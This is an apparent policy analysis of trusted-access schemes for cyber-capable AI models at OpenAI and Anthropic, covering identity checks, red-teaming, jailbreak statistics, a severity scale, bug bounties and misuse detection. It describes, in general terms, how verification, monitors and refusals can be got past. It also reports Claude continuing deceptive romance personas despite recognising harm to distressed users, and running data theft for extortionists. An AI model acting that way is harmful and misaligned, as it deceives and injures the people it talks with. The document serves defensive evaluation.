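OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the scheme as a pilot on 5 February. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers and began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). A small number of vetted users also got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work and to analyse programs without their source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that a June update made the model more permissive and more capable.

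In August OpenAI divided the scheme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue access therefore gives almost no extra help with advanced attacks. It mostly lets defenders do work such as analysing malware without being blocked. A criminal would gain far more from a Red account, so OpenAI has good reason to check Red applicants more strictly.

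GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, came out on 5 November. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber was little more capable than the ordinary model, and its main difference was that it refused less often. GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026). *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. Someone who stole access to GPT-6 Cyber would therefore get a stronger model as well as fewer refusals.

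OpenAI described these levels of access in late November 2026:

| Access | Who qualifies | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | None specific to security work | Secure coding, code review and fixing flaws, with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults applying for themselves, companies and government bodies | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key; for companies, business verification and a review by OpenAI | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but generally not on Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra |
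| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and a login that the organisation controls | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for this model | The Red checks and, by default, a list of internet addresses from which programs may connect | GPT-6 Cyber |

After an organisation is approved, its administrator must still switch on the wider access for particular staff or projects, which limits how many people can misuse it.

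### Anthropic's single model

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that secure the world's most critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before criminals could get a similar model. When it expanded the project, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Even so, according to *Openai daybreak security ai*, at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos.

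Anthropic later split access between Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of approved access that the company introduced in October:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit writing, for up to 75 people in an approved organisation.
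- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, capability tests of one also apply to the other, and Anthropic can widen or narrow a tier by changing the safeguards without training a new model. But a jailbreak of Fable could expose everything Mythos can do, whereas a jailbreak of Astra would not give an attacker GPT-6 Cyber. Keeping GPT-6 Cyber separate adds only modest protection, though, because OpenAI rates both of its models Critical. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym; Astra had already scored 42.4%.

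### How criminals could get approved access

Tests of the default product don't show how safe the wider-access tiers are, so each tier needs its own safety claim. A developer might claim that fewer than one in 200 approved accounts will come under the control of an unapproved user in the 90 days after release. To support this claim, it has to test each way someone could get around its checks.

An impostor can apply with forged documents, another person's passport or a shell company. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It prefers evidence of an organisation's security work that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Checks can also fail without forgery. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts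 and told their owners to apply again.

The best evidence would come from testers who apply under false identities with the developer's permission. The developer should report how many of them are approved for each tier of access, and how many honest applicants it rejects. If each false application independently had a 1% chance of approval, a gang that submitted 100 would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, so the testers should also check whether the developer notices when several applications come from the same people.

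A thief can instead take over an honest user's account. A physical security key stops most phishing because the thief cannot sign in with a password alone, but it does not help if malware controls a computer where the user has already signed in. Programs sign in with API keys, which are strings of characters that a thief can copy. Anthropic requires customers in its programme to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardened network, so a thief who had seven days' access to a similar model could complete about ten such attacks, one after another. A red team could try to hijack the accounts of customers who agree to the test, then report how often it succeeded and how long each stolen login kept working.

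Some approved users may sell their access. Both companies forbid this. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains the list of permitted network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber, which should stop a buyer from using a purchased API key at home. But a seller could relay the buyer's requests through the approved network. Investigators can look for approved accounts on criminal markets and track the price. If the price rises while demand stays steady, accounts are probably becoming harder to supply. The developer can also stage a resale and measure how long detection takes.

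Insiders who misuse their access are harder to catch because their identity, device and employer are all genuine. For Red Team Access, Anthropic expects background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, so the attestations are only as reliable as the audits that check them. A developer could inspect a random sample of customers. It could also arrange with a customer's management for an employee to request an attack on a test system outside the agreed scope, then record whether anyone notices. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a user sets, but this doesn't protect against an insider who lies about the scope.

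Many customers reach these models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI warned in April that it may have less direct knowledge of who is making a request and why on these platforms. Customers still need OpenAI's approval to use Daybreak on Amazon's service. Anthropic requires administrators to prove that they control the cloud account, and customers on Google's Agent Platform must also agree to share data. To test these controls, a developer can send the same prohibited requests through every platform, from both approved and unapproved accounts. The results should match across platforms, because criminals will choose the one with the weakest checks.

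Some customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their requests. The developer can still block a request as it arrives, but it can't search old traffic when it learns of a new method of attack. OpenAI generally requires these customers to set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic requires data retention unless an organisation has an exemption, and plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud systems they control. Testers can stage the same misuse from accounts with and without retention and compare how much the developer detects. The developer should also publish the share of approved traffic it can't review. If 400 of 1,000 approved accounts leave no records, a search that finds no past misuse covers only the other 600.

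### Who decides and who is left out

One concern about these schemes is that they let private companies decide which security professionals may use the strongest tools. OpenAI shares this concern. In April it wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria and more automated checks. Its practice falls somewhat short of this. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of customers, and its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed explanation would help impostors. But an independent reviewer could hear appeals in confidence, which would protect honest applicants without making the checks public.

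Anthropic publishes more specific criteria. For example, a penetration testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access by citing a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. However, customers of either company still depend on it remaining willing and able to serve them, as the suspension of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed.

Large organisations also find it easier to qualify. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Cisco among the early participants, though smaller security firms received grants. Individuals cannot apply for OpenAI's Red tier or Anthropic's Red Team Access. To qualify with Anthropic, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year's registration and two certified testers, so a talented newcomer may have to wait. OpenAI does not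 offer Daybreak in every region, which can also be a barrier for defenders abroad.

The companies have responded mainly with subsidies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, starting in the United States. OpenAI has also promised half-price Blue access to every verified US government entity. This should help a small American utility that could not afford the tools, but it does not help a researcher in a country that Daybreak does not serve. Products that return a list of flaws without giving customers direct control of the model may reach more of these people, since they carry less risk of misuse. To show whether access is fair, a developer could publish approval rates and waiting times by country, size of organisation and tier.

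Applicants also give up some privacy. They hand over identity documents, and the records of their work may describe unfixed flaws that a thief could exploit. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that they might be helping to train a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, later told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Developers need some records for monitoring, but customers shouldn't have to rely on a clarification to a reporter. A contract could limit the records to safety work and set a date for deleting them, and an outside auditor could check compliance.

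The most basic objection to identity checks is that they do not show what a user intends to do. A person with a real passport can commit a crime, and a foreign intelligence service can supply its officers with a genuine company and a plausible history. Checks still make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and they may help police find an offender. Both effects are much weaker against a spy whose own government provides the papers.

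Developers can partly close this gap by checking that the user has permission to test each target. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. A stronger check would require the user to put a code from the developer on the website before the model attacks it, as website owners already do to prove they control a domain. This would have exposed a false claim of ownership in OpenAI's live website example. This check works less well for downloaded software, because anyone with a copy can look for flaws and use them against others who run it.

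### Access checks against fraud

A developer can reserve help with exploits for approved users because security is a fairly small profession and some of its requests are distinctive. Scammers, however, mostly need help with friendly conversation, which every customer expects from a model. Requiring proof of identity for that help would burden millions of honest people, and a patient scammer could still pass the check. The access tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic cover technical security work, so they offer little protection against romance scams.

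Access checks could work better for features that let one person deceive many others. A developer could require an account to belong to a verified business before it can clone voices, place automated calls or run hundreds of conversations at once. This could limit how many victims each criminal can handle.

The benefit of limiting unverified accounts depends on how much an extra account costs. The invented gang spends $2 on each of its 5,000 monthly conversations. If the developer allows 50 conversations per unverified account, the gang needs 100 accounts. At $10 each, these add only 20 cents to the cost of a conversation. Each account would have to cost $2,400 to bring the cost per conversation back to the $50 that the gang paid without AI. A limit on volume therefore achieves little unless the developer can also link accounts that belong to the same gang.

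Stricter identity checks may not make accounts expensive enough to deter fraud. A gang could force trafficked workers in a scam compound to open accounts with their own documents and faces, which would pass the checks because they are real. A developer that relies on identity checks to prevent fraud should have testers try to get a hundred working accounts, then report what the accounts cost and how many were still open after a month.

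## Attacking the safeguards and rating the failures

A developer that relies on refusals, classifiers and identity checks to contain a dangerous model needs to know how hard these safeguards are to beat. It therefore has a red team of people, AI systems or both attack them and report how well the attacks worked. If the team finds no jailbreaks, the safeguards may be strong, or the team may have been small, hurried or poorly paid. Readers can't tell which unless they know how the developer ran the test.

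### Designing the test

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations, and AISI tested the safeguards separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the private teams had worked on many earlier launches, so they knew the company's policies and could build on their old attacks. This experience makes them better attackers. But a firm that wants another contract has a reason to please its client, and a team that returns every time may keep trying the same kinds of attack. A developer can reduce both problems by adding a new team in each round and by inviting a government body that doesn't depend on the developer's fees.

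The team also needs enough time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that testers could still jailbreak every leading model, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A five-hour test would have missed the seven-hour jailbreak. OpenAI's private teams had access to GPT-5.6 for more than a month, but readers need to know how many hours of skilled work that involved.

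Testers can work through an ordinary account, as a criminal would, or get inside information. OpenAI let its testers read the reasoning of the model that checks answers and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI also gave AISI unreleased prototypes and switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack the others one at a time. Such help partly makes up for testers having less time than criminals, who can keep trying for months. But it also makes the testers' time to a first jailbreak a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. A developer can get both kinds of evidence by giving one team inside information and another team only ordinary accounts that can be banned.

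How a team is paid affects how hard it tries to break the safeguards. A team on a flat fee earns the same whether or not it finds anything, and one paid only for successes may give up on a well-protected model. A daily rate plus a large bonus for each serious jailbreak avoids both problems, as long as someone other than the developer decides which jailbreaks are serious.

The developer should finalize the list of prohibited requests before the test and hide it from the staff who train the safeguards, who could otherwise teach the system to refuse those particular requests. The requests should match the claim being tested. To support a claim about exploits for recent flaws, testers should ask for working exploits for such flaws, not general advice about hacking. For fraud, each request should cover a whole job, such as keeping twenty invented victims in conversation for a month.

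Graders then have to decide whether an answer would have helped a criminal. Some jailbreaks degrade the model so much that its answers are useless. OpenAI checks for this by having the jailbroken model attempt CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found, so this jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after repairs.

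Large automated tests produce too many answers for people to read. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran hundreds of thousands of attempts against three Anthropic models, based on 7,826 harmful aims. It counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. If each judge wrongly called 10% of harmless answers harmful, a single judge would report 10,000 false successes in 100,000 harmless answers, but four or more of five independent judges would agree on only about 46. The rule also misses some real successes. If each judge recognises 80% of harmful answers, the panel recognises only about 74%. AI judges also tend to make similar mistakes, so people should still check a sample of both the successes and the failures.

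After a repair, the team should repeat the original attack, try variations on it and then search for new attacks, because repeating the original can show only that the developer has blocked that one. The team also has to test the exact version that customers will use, and the developer should measure false refusals again.

### What red teams have found

In spring 2026, AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to Digital Watch, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. This is strong evidence that the original safeguards were weak against experts. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked because the version it received was misconfigured.

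AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its July release, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model kept its abilities and could carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. This suggests that the repairs were too narrow, which is a more serious problem than any single jailbreak.

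FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, got a more favourable result for the same model later that month. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000. It jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

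These two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. AISI had extensive inside information, and OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported by the time FAR.AI published its ranking. FAR.AI also found no working attack, so the $14,000 is only a lower bound on the cost of finding one.

OpenAI then tested GPT-6 Astra and reports that four private teams found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To count, an attack had to get past the company's policies and leave the model able to do the work. But OpenAI's own automated search, which could read Astra's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The private teams' failure therefore did not prove that Astra's safeguards had no serious gaps. OpenAI put repairs in place and continued to test them.

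OpenAI does not describe any jailbreak test by AISI in its account of this red-teaming. This omission is significant for a model rated Critical, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks in both earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI does report that neither the old cyber jailbreaks it retried nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench.

The amount of computing developers use for automated attacks is hard to compare. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised chip) to attack GPT-5.6. It reports 200,000 for Astra, but that figure covers only one part of the work and excludes the computing that the attacking models used. OpenAI also considers its newer attackers more efficient. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI tested Astra more or less thoroughly than GPT-5.6.

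### Reading a refusal rate

In OpenAI's test of its models without their production safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

Part of the gap exists because AI attackers had written the prompts to beat OpenAI's earlier models. Prompts written to beat Astra would probably succeed more often. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise its training examples.

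A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the same prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Even a rate of 91.5% offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

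> 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

Replacing 91.5% with the limits of the confidence interval gives answers from 44% to 71%. The same calculation gives more than 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Real attempts are not independent, which can lower or raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 8.5% of the prompts always beat Astra and the rest never do. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it ten times still has only an 8.5% chance of success. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt. Once they find a universal jailbreak, nearly every later request succeeds, so the average refusal rate no longer describes what they can do.

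OpenAI also ran a test that comes closer to this behaviour, in which automated attackers adapted to the model's answers over several messages. When an attacker had *n* attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models. A regulator can learn more from results for several values of *n* than from a single refusal rate, because they show how quickly protection falls as an attacker persists.

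The other safeguards should stop some of the attempts that get past the model. The monitors on GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the harmful cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test. If Astra's monitors caught the same share, and their failures were unrelated to the model's, about 1.6% of attempts would get past both. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts would then fall from 59% to about 15%. Account bans could reduce that chance further by stopping some attackers before they made all ten attempts.

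But the failures probably overlap, because a good attacker looks for a request that gets past both the model and the monitors, as AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 did. The 15% is therefore an optimistic estimate, and a developer has to attack the complete system to get a more accurate one.

If testers fail in all of 300 independent attempts, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, they would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), and an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within 69 attempts.

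These calculations also assume that the 300 attempts are all different. If three testers each send 100 variations on one idea, the developer may learn little more than from three attempts. The developer should therefore report the number of testers and distinct methods along with the number of attempts.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and customers lost access to two models for weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about Fable's release several times and that officials had not objected.

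Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to find flaws and write an exploit. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the most detailed account of what followed, Amazon called administration officials about its report on the night of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

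Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

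Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and others, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. It told officials that the technique was fairly simple and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Its later tests showed that weaker models could do the same work. By Anthropic's account, the technique had worked only on requests within the safety margin, which are probably harmless.

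The government took it much more seriously. One official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the suspension would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Amazon would not discuss details, and a spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks.

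Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. CyberScoop quoted Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush. Padilla welcomed the end of the controls but thought the administration's AI policy showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

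Anthropic had the better argument about this particular finding, because criminals could get the same help from weaker models. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, and Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong. Their judgement is notable because the same department had imposed the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

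Officials still had a reasonable worry that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not address. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, so a method that gets slightly past the safeguards might lead to one that gets much further. More testing could have addressed it, and by 30 June expert testers had found no universal jailbreak. But on 12 June the two sides had no agreed scale for rating how serious the finding was.

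### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic proposed such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), after the suspension and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
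| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | Experts can work much faster, or the model produces expert-level work |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | The technique works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public or very easy to find |

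The grader adds the four scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader may raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the model has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software or if a fix is unlikely soon.

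One of Anthropic's published examples concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find this flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it. Under the rules, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however easy it is to find or use.

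The same jailbreak would have scored higher in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon finding would probably also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The scale would have been useful in that dispute because both sides would have had to say what the jailbreak gave an attacker. But the government might hesitate to adopt it, because Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could do the same, and under the scale it then proposed, that argument alone can reduce any jailbreak's score to zero.

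The jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 are harder to score. They would score high on breadth and probably on capability gain. But a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on discoverability, even if another skilled team could find it within hours. AISI had inside information, though, so a criminal might need much longer. A better rule would be to score how hard the technique is to find again and treat secrecy as a separate, temporary protection.

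Security specialists have had similar arguments about how to rate software flaws, which they score from 0 to 10 on a scale called CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes Anthropic's proposal but points out that CVSS ratings don't account for where the affected software runs or whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The US cyber security agency has stopped using the ratings to set repair deadlines for federal bodies. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers.

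Resilient Cyber also argues that the companies whose models are scored should not own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. Resilient Cyber's author has an interest in the outcome, having helped found OWASP's AI scoring project, but the point about ownership is sound. Some shared scale will be necessary for a long time. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Red teams still have to measure how long an attacker needs to find a prompt that works, because the proof does not cover that.

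The scale does not cover fraud. Its capability gain axis measures added skill in cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that let one scammer manage a thousand friendly conversations would score low on it. A version for fraud could replace this axis with the number of extra victims one criminal could handle.

### Bug bounties and reporting

Because new jailbreaks will keep appearing after release, developers also depend on outsiders to report them. Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay people who find flaws and report them privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that AI developers have copied this system badly. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the developers they criticise.

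They first complain that most developers have no proper channel for reporting a jailbreak. They found concrete routes only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

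The second complaint is about secrecy. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

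Their third complaint is that developers themselves grade the reports, often against criteria that researchers cannot see. A developer that wants to advertise how well its model withstood testing has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. FAR.AI has found that, even with Gleave's contacts, developers dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to fix them.

The developers' published policies address some of these complaints. After the June suspension, Anthropic opened a cyber programme for Fable 5 on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise this programme, but it doesn't pay researchers and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic has also promised to monitor its main reporting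 channels round the clock and to start on temporary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

OpenAI has a 24-hour response programme for new findings and is working with other companies on a common rating system. Its bounty rules still place all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

Google rejects the idea more fundamentally, arguing that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block some whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 partly supports Google, since new jailbreaks kept appearing after each repair. But the need for long-term work is a poor reason not to collect reports, because a developer can't start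 work on a weakness it hasn't heard about. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons, they found no way to describe a method and no assurance that anyone would respond.

Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. A time limit would protect against this without silencing researchers permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep prompts and harmful answers secret but be allowed to describe their findings in general terms after the developer fixes the problem or a set period passes. They also want exceptions for warning governments and other developers, and they call for public grading criteria and an independent way to appeal grades.

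In the long run, they want an independent body to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish figures on how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center, though developers can still ignore the reports.

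## Detecting and reporting misuse after release

Some criminals will get past even well-tested safeguards, and others will never trigger them because each of their requests looks innocent. So after release, a developer has to search live traffic for misuse, stop what it finds and warn the people affected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish reports on some of the cases they find.

### From a flag to a ban

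Detection often starts with an automated flag. A classifier may flag a request for malware, or a simpler check may detect that someone is suddenly using a customer's API key from another country. Because most flags are false alarms when misuse is rare, the developer needs more evidence before it acts.

A developer can find some evidence of misuse by linking accounts and conversations, for instance through shared payment cards, internet addresses or blocks of instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes about 70 fake news websites that looked independent. They all ran on the same hosting setup, so investigators could trace them to a single Claude account.

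Investigators then read the linked conversations, work out what the group is doing and compare their findings with public records and other companies' data. If they confirm misuse, the developer bans the accounts and trains its automated checks to recognise the same behaviour. It may also warn victims, other companies and the police. Anthropic also publishes technical clues, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, so other organisations can check their own networks for them.

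A ban may only interrupt the misuse. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba was using to train its own models on Claude's answers. The traffic quickly moved to another set of accounts. Other attackers use API keys stolen from honest customers, so their requests look like the customers' own. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

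### A case of data theft and extortion

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Anthropic suspects several criminals of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it.

One of the criminals, a French speaker, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. These keys, and others collected from the code-sharing site GitHub, enabled most of the breaches Anthropic links to this person. Once inside a company, the criminals typically gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving customer data. Claude worked out how the unfamiliar systems fitted together, wrote the necessary programs and ran them. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens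 for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

The criminals had done serious harm by the time Anthropic stopped them. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They used one victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

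Anthropic banned the criminals' accounts and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. It doesn't explain how it first detected the criminals or how long they had been using Claude, so outsiders can't judge whether it could have stopped them sooner.

### A case of fake dating apps

The report's one scam case concerns an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the profiles as real people, but Claude played about three-quarters of them. Users paid for coins to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which helped calm suspicions.

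In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of up to about 94 per person. The operation shows that a model can already carry on a very large number of deceptive conversations, although selling coins is a less damaging fraud than taking someone's savings.

Refusals and message filters failed almost completely. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in effectively every conversation that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its private reasoning but continued anyway.

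Anthropic doesn't say how it first noticed the studio. Most of the accounts came through Chinese resellers, and Anthropic says its general checks for abusive accounts often catch these. Some of the bans may therefore have resulted from how the studio got access rather than from signs of fraud. A similar studio with properly registered accounts might have lasted longer.

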